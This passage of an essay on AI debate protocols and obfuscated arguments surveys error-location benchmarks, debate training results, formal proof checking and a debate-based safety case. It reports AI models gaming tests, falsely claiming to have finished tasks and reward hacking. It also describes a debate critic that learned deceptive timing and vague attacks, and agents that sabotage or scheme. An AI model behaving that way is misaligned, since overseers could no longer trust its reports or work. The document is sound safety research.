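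In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and got considerably different results. OpenAI's o3 averaged about 84% across the five tasks. The table compares o3 with GPT-4 and includes GPT-4's scores for merely detecting a wrong answer.

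| Task | Average number of steps | GPT-4, detecting a wrong answer (F1) | GPT-4, locating the first error (%) | o3, locating the first error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 84.5 | 40.7 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 81.5 | 35.0 | 64.3 |
| Completing brackets | 24.5 | 62.3 | 17.1 | 88.7 |

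GPT-4's detection and location scores use different measures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap between the two abilities. The detection score is a weighted F1, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms. In the set Tyen and colleagues used to measure detection, 85% of the final answers were wrong, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 78. GPT-4 beat that score on only two of the five tasks. It was therefore poor at detecting errors as well as locating them, and these scores are weak evidence that it detected errors it couldn't locate.

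These results are much better evidence that models used to lack skill. The solutions were short, and ordinary people could find the errors. The greatest improvement was on the task with the longest solutions, where GPT-4 was right 17.1% of the time and o3 88.7%. More time to think seems to explain part of the improvement. Von Recum and colleagues also tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of a Qwen model, both the same size. The reasoning version located 50.8% of the errors in word sorting and the ordinary version 2.8%, although they scored almost the same on arithmetic. Even o3 scored only 64.3% on word sorting, but newer models may well do better.

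Knowing only where a mistake is can help a model correct its answer. When Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it continue from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they chose the location at random, it corrected between 5% and 22%.

### Errors in competition mathematics

The errors in those puzzles are rather artificial. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, built from 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems that range from primary school to olympiad level. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each, if there was one. As before, a critic has to identify the step containing that error or say that the solution is correct.

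The score combines two percentages. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions it accepts, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

GPT-4o scored 61.9 on average, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Both did worse on harder problems. GPT-4o scored 79.2 on the easiest set and 53.5 on Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets, while o1-mini scored 93.2 and 82.4 on the same sets.

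These scores don't show whether a critic missed an error or detected it but named the wrong step. A critic that always judged correctly whether a solution contained an error, but named the right step in only half of the flawed solutions, would score 67. A critic that accepted two thirds of the sound solutions and named the right step in two thirds of the flawed ones would also score 67. If the second critic reports no error in the remaining third of flawed solutions, its problem is detection. Only the first critic would be vulnerable to an obfuscated argument in the way that Barnes and Christiano describe. To separate the two problems, a test has to record how often the critic correctly reports an error but gives the wrong location.

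ProcessBench also revealed many errors that a critic would miss by checking only the final answer. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% of those to primary-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Solving the problem independently does not alert a critic to these errors, although it does reveal that an obfuscated argument is wrong.

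Experts also found it difficult to locate flaws. Zheng and colleagues had to give the experts reference solutions, because they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The researchers kept adding experts until three agreed in their assessment of a solution, and discarded the solution if five experts weren't enough. They discarded about 30%. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones.

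This procedure gives the benchmark reliable labels, but it also removes the solutions that matter most here, those in which experts can't agree where the argument fails. A perfect score on ProcessBench would therefore show that a critic can find errors that human experts can find with a reference solution, but not that it can find obfuscated ones.

A critic can name the right step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly blamed the second step of a problem about handshakes but then gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. The paper therefore uses a stricter version of ProcessBench, in which the critic also has to give a correction that leads to a valid solution. In a debate, such a lucky guess might be enough to choose the right branch once, but the critic would then have to choose again within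 that step.

Researchers still use ProcessBench to test models trained to score each step of a solution. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best result came from a model trained on a large additional set of step-by-step labels. A model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real annotations, scored very low. So far, training a model to locate errors seems to work best with labels that show where the errors are. Nobody could provide such labels for an argument whose flaw is infeasible to find, except perhaps by planting the flaw deliberately.

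### Getting past an error without naming it

A model can also detect a problem in its own reasoning without identifying the faulty step. In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered it at a chosen point and had the same model continue. Some changes introduced a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The models still usually reached the right answer, but they did worse when the change came early.

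Phrases that express doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were important to these recoveries. Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a way that was meant to preserve its content but removed many of these phrases. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes lengthened the reasoning by more than 200%.

This is encouraging for a model that only has to reach the right answer, because it can abandon a doubtful line of reasoning and start again. A critic in recursive debate can't do that, because it has to name the faulty step. A test of recovery is therefore weak evidence of whether the critic could win the debate.

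### What happens when language models debate

Most debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 used reading comprehension tasks, which give a dishonest debater little chance to hide an error in a long argument. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly increase judges' accuracy, until *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a significant increase.

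More recent experiments use mathematics, code and logic, where a critic has to follow the reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained language models on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers and assigning rewards. When a single model trained without an opponent, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. It had learned to give wrong answers that the judge rewarded, which is called reward hacking. With debate, accuracy rose along with rewards.

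A smaller set of training runs, published in July 2026, shows how debate can improve answers while the critic becomes less honest. A proposer solved a competition problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The researchers compared debate with two simpler forms of training:

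- In one, the proposer had no opponent and only had to convince the judge. They expected this to do worst.
- In the other, the proposer earned its reward for answers that were actually correct. They expected this to do best.

The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate's results fell between those of the two alternatives, as the researchers had predicted. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods differed little, because that judge could already distinguish correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly. These results are only a promising sign, because there was one run of each kind and the researchers had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer without an opponent.

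The critic learned to attack every solution as harshly as possible. In the four-turn version, it often began by agreeing with the proposer, then declared the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly.

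The critic's complaints were often vague. In the examples the researchers quote, it says that a solution falls short of a complete proof, without naming a faulty step. This is the tactic a dishonest critic uses against a sound argument, and here it persuaded the judge. The researchers suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

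A stricter rule would be to ignore any critique that doesn't name a step. That should stop the vague complaints, and it would do little harm in competition mathematics, where an honest critic can usually find the error. But under the same rule, an honest critic loses to an obfuscated argument. How much harm this would do depends on how often honest critics can't find the flaw, which the experiment didn't measure.

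Training runs are expensive, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates them by having models generate several versions of a contribution and keeping the best one. Choosing from ten versions raised accuracy by 20–40%, and in some cases made debaters exploit the judge's weaknesses. Extra rounds of debate reduced this exploitation. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no clear difference, possibly because an unoptimised critic could already find most of the errors in these tasks, which came from standard tests of programming, visual puzzles and formal proof.

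*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate was better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. A separate research note found little or no gain from debate over a lone judge in a test on spotting flawed research.

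When a weak judge gains nothing from a debate, the critic may have missed the flaw, or it may have named the flaw to a judge who couldn't recognise it. A researcher would have to check the critic's claims separately to tell which happened, and only the first failure could be due to obfuscation.

Guan and Hou, who trained models with prover-estimator debate, were interested in obfuscation from the start, but they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure how well the models dealt with them. They recommend getting the judge's verdicts, the quality of the subclaims and the estimator's probabilities to a reasonable standard before testing the protocol on deep argument trees with hidden errors and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

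### Lack of skill and intractable search

A critic may fail to find a flaw because it lacks the skill to recognise it or because it has too many places to look. The two failures look the same from the outside, since in both cases the critic reports that something is wrong but can't locate it. However, using a better model affects them very differently.

Nearly all the failures in the tests above seem to be due to lack of skill. The flawed solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench have fewer than nine steps on average. A critic can check every step in order, and a solution ten times as long would take roughly ten times the work. Scores on such tests should keep rising as models get better, as they did from GPT-4 to o3.

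In an obfuscated argument with two subclaims per claim, each extra level doubles the work of searching the leaves. A critic with 1,000 times as much computing power can therefore search a tree only about ten levels deeper, and the dishonest debater can cancel this advantage by extending the debate by ten rounds.

Better models may also help because a model that understands a subject more deeply may see at once which branch looks wrong. Finding the flaw would then depend on skill, even where the search had looked intractable. Quite possibly, many physics arguments are like this, and the people who debated them in 2019 just didn't know enough. There is much less reason to expect a shortcut for factoring a 617-digit number.

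The dishonest debater also improves, because it is normally a copy of the same model. Saunders and colleagues saw a mild version of this in 2022. Larger models wrote summaries with fewer flaws that people could find, and the remaining flaws were harder to criticise. As models grew, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise, which is encouraging for debate. However, Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether this would continue if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, as they would be in debate.

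An experiment could separate the two causes by varying the size of the argument and the critic's computing power independently. It would need false conclusions that the critic can recognise by some method other than finding the error, and arguments of increasing depth, each with a single error. If a critic with fixed computing power does almost as well on deep arguments as on shallow ones, it has some way of telling which branch to follow. If its success falls towards the level of random guessing while it can still recognise the conclusion as false, the search is probably too hard for it. Comparing several generations of models on the same arguments would show whether greater skill helps.

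In a realistic test, whoever writes an argument shouldn't know where its error is. ProcessBench is closer to this than a test with planted flaws, because the models that wrote its solutions made their mistakes by accident. Its solutions can share every feature of an obfuscated argument except its size, and that size makes finding the flaw intractable.

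## Checking code, proofs and research produced by AI

A reviewer who suspects a mistake but can't find it may be able to check the work another way. People can run a program to see what it does, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Neither method works for most research conclusions and draft laws, so hidden errors in them are harder to deal with.

### Code

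In the pull-request debate, the reviewer could name the library call it objected to, but reviewers often have only a suspicion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that finding bugs by reading code is hard, but a program's structure often suggests where they are. In prover-estimator debate, a suspicious reviewer gives the suspect parts a low probability of working. The code's author then has to supply enough tests to make such a low estimate unreasonable.

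Suppose the reviewer thinks a function that handles dates has a 60% chance of working, and that a faulty version would pass any one test half the time. If the function passes five independent tests, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5^5} \approx 0.98.$$

Nobody had to say where the bug might be. But if all five tests exercise the same case, they provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is only 75%. The author therefore has to test cases that could fail for different reasons, such as leap years and time zone changes.

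Tests are most informative about ordinary use. A program that fails on one in 1,000 of its users' inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn at random from those inputs, but a bug that appears on one input in a million has a 99.7% chance of going undetected. Such a bug may not matter in a photo editor, but an attacker can search for the one input that opens a security hole. Tests can also contain the programmer's mistakes. If the programmer has misunderstood what the program is for, the tests will probably be wrong in the same way. Tests run with the wrong library version would have missed the bug in the pull request.

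An AI author may also try to pass the tests without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that AI companies reported for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary tasks, where a model can pass honestly, but they are a reason for reviewers to write some of the tests themselves and keep them hidden from the AI author.

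Doubly-efficient debate would require much more of the author. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Proofs that a computer checks

When people can state exactly what a program should do, they can ask for a proof that the program does it. Microsoft developed the programming language Lean partly for this purpose, and mathematicians later adopted it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains the idea behind such tools, the Curry–Howard correspondence. The correspondence treats a mathematical statement as a type (a specification of what kind of thing a program produces) and a proof as a program of that type. Checking the proof then means checking that the program has the right type.

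A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs by testing every inference against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, like any software. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

Formal proof removes the need for a critic who can locate errors, because Lean's kernel checks every step. A judge who checks only 50 of an argument's 1,000 steps learns very little. In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater could claim that each interval contains no factor. In Lean, it would have to prove every one of those claims, which it couldn't do because one of them is false.

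People wanted such a check long before AI systems wrote proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a theorem is about all fluids with certain properties, but a slip in the definition makes it impossible for any fluid to have them. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a short proof of it. An author can also add an assumption as an axiom or use a placeholder for an unproved step. Lean flags the placeholder with a warning, but a careless reader may overlook it.

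gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many people now producing Lean proofs with AI are new to the language and may not know about such pitfalls. The blog recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using independent tools to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements. A reviewer then has far less to read. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that someone who wanted to check the translation into Lean had to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. The definitions behind those statements still matter, and for a technical result they may take an expert some time to check.

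### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and OpenAI grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the principal results had Lean proofs. If each family has one principal result, more than 200 lacked a Lean proof, and people would have to check them another way.

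OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

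Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Either way, someone found it within about a day, so this wasn't an obfuscated argument. A wrong sign is easy to confirm once someone points to it, but this one invalidated three papers, which shows how much can depend on one step.

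Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. He said mathematicians would need time to accept the results.

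Experts' usual ways of judging a paper have also become less reliable. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao of UCLA said that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". Experts could also reject a correct paper because it is unreadable. A mathematician writing about the release in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Nobody can tell whether such a paper is correct without checking it.

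The same mathematician asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its output described at least one of them as "a serious hallucination". The quoted output identifies no faulty step, so a reader can't tell whether that judgment was based on something false in the result or only on how surprising the claim was.

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. Readers can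 therefore rely on the code to establish that the theorem is true, provided the code states it correctly, but they can't assume that Lean has checked a method they want to reuse from the paper.

Formally checking a result can take much less time than finding it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The kernel, the program that checks formal proofs, can also handle very long ones. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. No person could have checked it line by line, and a critic reading lines at random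 would have had almost no chance of finding an isolated error.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, is at the other extreme. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists in the required mathematical sense, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is public, no outside critic can find a flaw in it, formalise it or even raise an informed doubt about it.

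### Research without a mechanical check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, are those where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, have no clear criteria for judging an answer. The researchers are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

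Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI systems do most of the research on making their successors safe. People would combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if every AI system doing the research were trying to help. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

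In other sciences, later work usually exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and new theory forced them to abandon it. Developers of a dangerous AI system may not be able to rely on later correction, because they might discover the mistake only after deploying the system.

The error may lie in how results are combined rather than in any one paper. Suppose the prior chance that a system is scheming is 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are $2^{10}$ to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and add nothing to each other, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. Treating the papers as independent in the second case is a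 mistake, but a critic who has to name a false paper can't point it out, because every paper can be correct.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing debate protocols don't deal satisfactorily with this. That conclusion may be a little too harsh on prover-estimator debate, because its estimator can represent that ten papers are likely to fail together, although this takes 1,024 probabilities. But everyone must first agree on a rule for drawing a conclusion from the papers, and choosing that rule is much of what researchers find difficult.

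Breaking a research question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for judgement. One of the smallest questions in a debate might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the system that developers want to deploy. Experts may disagree about this even after reading everything. Decomposition still helps if people answer the smaller questions more reliably than the original one, but nobody knows how often they do in this kind of research.

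One proposal is to make the argument smaller by having an AI system periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A second system would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and its success would show how much information they had preserved. People would then have fewer studies, and fewer connections between them, to check. However, if the original conclusions were mistaken, a condensed version that let the second system predict them would still score well.

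Some safety research can be checked with benchmarks instead of judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of faults such as deception and flattery. A method counted as working if it did well on benchmarks chosen in advance. The best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. This is a good sign for well-understood faults, where benchmarks can be used much as tests are used for code. But just as code can pass its tests and still be wrong, a method can improve the score without removing the fault.

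### A law with a few damaging phrases

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the cost of human review with the example of Robert Moses, who gained enormous power in New York without holding elected office. Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker*, describes how Moses drafted laws with a few key phrases that gave him this power. The legislators who sponsored and voted for the laws didn't realise what they were granting. If a language model drafted laws, knowledgeable lawyers would have to check every line, which would be far too expensive for each training example. The post instead proposes using an equally skilled opponent, an "anti-Robert Moses".

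Such an opponent would probably do well against Moses. He knew which phrases mattered, so a critic with the same knowledge could find them and explain their effect to a legislator. The critic would have much more trouble if the damage came from several clauses interacting with hundreds of existing laws in a way the drafter hadn't foreseen either. It might know from experience that a draft of this length nearly always gives someone an unintended power, but be unable to say which clause does.

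Neither testing nor formal proof is a good substitute for finding the flaw in a legal draft. Lawyers can try a draft on imagined cases, as programmers test code, but the harmful case is likely to be one nobody imagined. A formal proof would need an exact definition of "unintended power". The draft is also fragile in the sense that matters for stability, because a single clause that gives someone such a power makes the claim that the draft gives it to nobody false.

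### Obfuscated arguments in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They mainly consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. Their argument rests on four claims.

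1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

If obfuscated arguments win, the second claim fails. Buhl and colleagues support it by comparing debate with a hypothetical process in which judges examine every path through the argument tree, which would take far too much work to carry out. They have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process mostly gives true ones. When an argument is obfuscated, debate and the process can give different answers, because examining every path would expose the false leaf, while a debate along one path would probably miss it.

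The failure would affect the rest of the case. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and would need 20 bad ones to sabotage a paper. With an error rate of 0.1%, developers would expect one bad action per run. If obfuscation let an error rate of 5% go undetected, they should expect 50. Their calculation for the fourth claim would still look correct, but it would use the wrong error rate.

Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that the debate protocol approximates the full process, as evidence for the link that obfuscation threatens. They wrote before the prover-estimator paper appeared and hoped it would supply one. The corrected theorem partly does this, but only for questions where the prover has a stable argument and knows the answers to her subclaims. The safety case also needs evidence that small errors in the inputs wouldn't change the full process's answers. Buhl and colleagues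 weren't sure how to support this, so they left that part blank.

They regard instability as a problem for usefulness more than for safety, because they expect the protocol to return no answer to unstable questions. The protocol is then safe only if developers can recognise those questions. In the published protocol, however, the prover always gives an answer. The main sign that something is wrong is a low average reward, which developers can't use to identify which answers to discard.

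Buhl and colleagues add a further check for the final paper. A version of the model trained for this check debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition works well against errors that a critic has a reasonable chance of finding. But suppose a critic finds a hidden flaw in one debate in 1,000, and the judge rejects any paper on mistaken grounds in 5% of debates. After 20 independent debates, the developers would reject 64% of sound papers and 65% of flawed ones.

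Buhl and colleagues don't claim that anyone could make a strong safety case this way today. Among other things, they want experiments on whether obfuscated arguments arise and whether instability is a real problem.

### What to do about an objection without a location

If a critic says that a piece of work is wrong but can't show where, the overseer can reject the work, demand a more robust argument, have the work checked in full, or accept it with a stated probability that it is wrong. The best choice depends on that probability and on how serious a mistake would be.

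Let $p$ be the probability that the work is flawed, $V$ the value of using sound work and $L$ the loss from using flawed work. A full check takes time $C$. Asking for a more robust argument takes time $D$, and the author of sound work can provide one with probability $s$. For simplicity, assume that flawed work never passes either test. The table gives the average result of each policy in hours of staff time, with $p = 10\%$, $V = 100$, $C = 40$, $D = 10$ and $s = 60\%$.

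| Policy | Average result | If a flaw costs 100 hours | If a flaw costs 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Demand a more robust argument | $s(1-p)V - D$ | 44 | 44 |
| Pay for a full check | $(1-p)V - C$ | 50 | 50 |
| Accept with a stated probability | $(1-p)V - pL$ | 80 | −410 |

Rejection loses 90 hours of expected value from sound work, though the table shows no loss for it. It also gives every critic a veto. If developers trained a critic under this rule, it would learn to object to everything, much as the critic did in the competition-mathematics experiment. Rejection makes most sense in cases like the draft law, where a mistake could be very harmful and the legislature can keep the existing law for now.

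Demanding a more robust argument shifts work to the author. For code, this may mean a day of writing tests, and a critic who objects falsely can cause only a limited delay. But in this example, 40% of authors with sound work fail to meet the demand, and the figure would be much higher in pure mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates most proofs. In research, an author may respond with ten more studies that share the original assumption, so the overseer should ask for evidence that would still hold if that assumption were false.

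A full check is better than accepting the work without one whenever the check takes less time than $pL$, which is 500 hours in the last column. In mathematics, that could easily be enough time to formalise a proof. For a safety assessment based on thousands of judgements, 500 hours might cover only a small part of the work, and reviewers who share a bias could check all of it and still miss the error. No practical amount of time is enough to check an exponentially large argument tree in full.

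Acceptance is clearly best when people can quickly undo the damage, as with a website change they can reverse in minutes. But if a flaw would waste 5,000 hours, acceptance beats rejection only when $p$ is below about 2%, so the overseer needs a much better estimate of $p$ than "there may be something wrong".

An overseer could get that estimate from the critic's record, though not from the objection itself. Developers could take a random sample of the work that a critic has objected to in this way and pay to have each piece checked in full. If they found flaws in 20 out of 200 pieces, 10% would be a reasonable starting value for $p$. However, the sample could include only work short enough to check in full, and a critic that is right about 20-page proofs one time in ten may be right much more or less often about 1,000-page ones.
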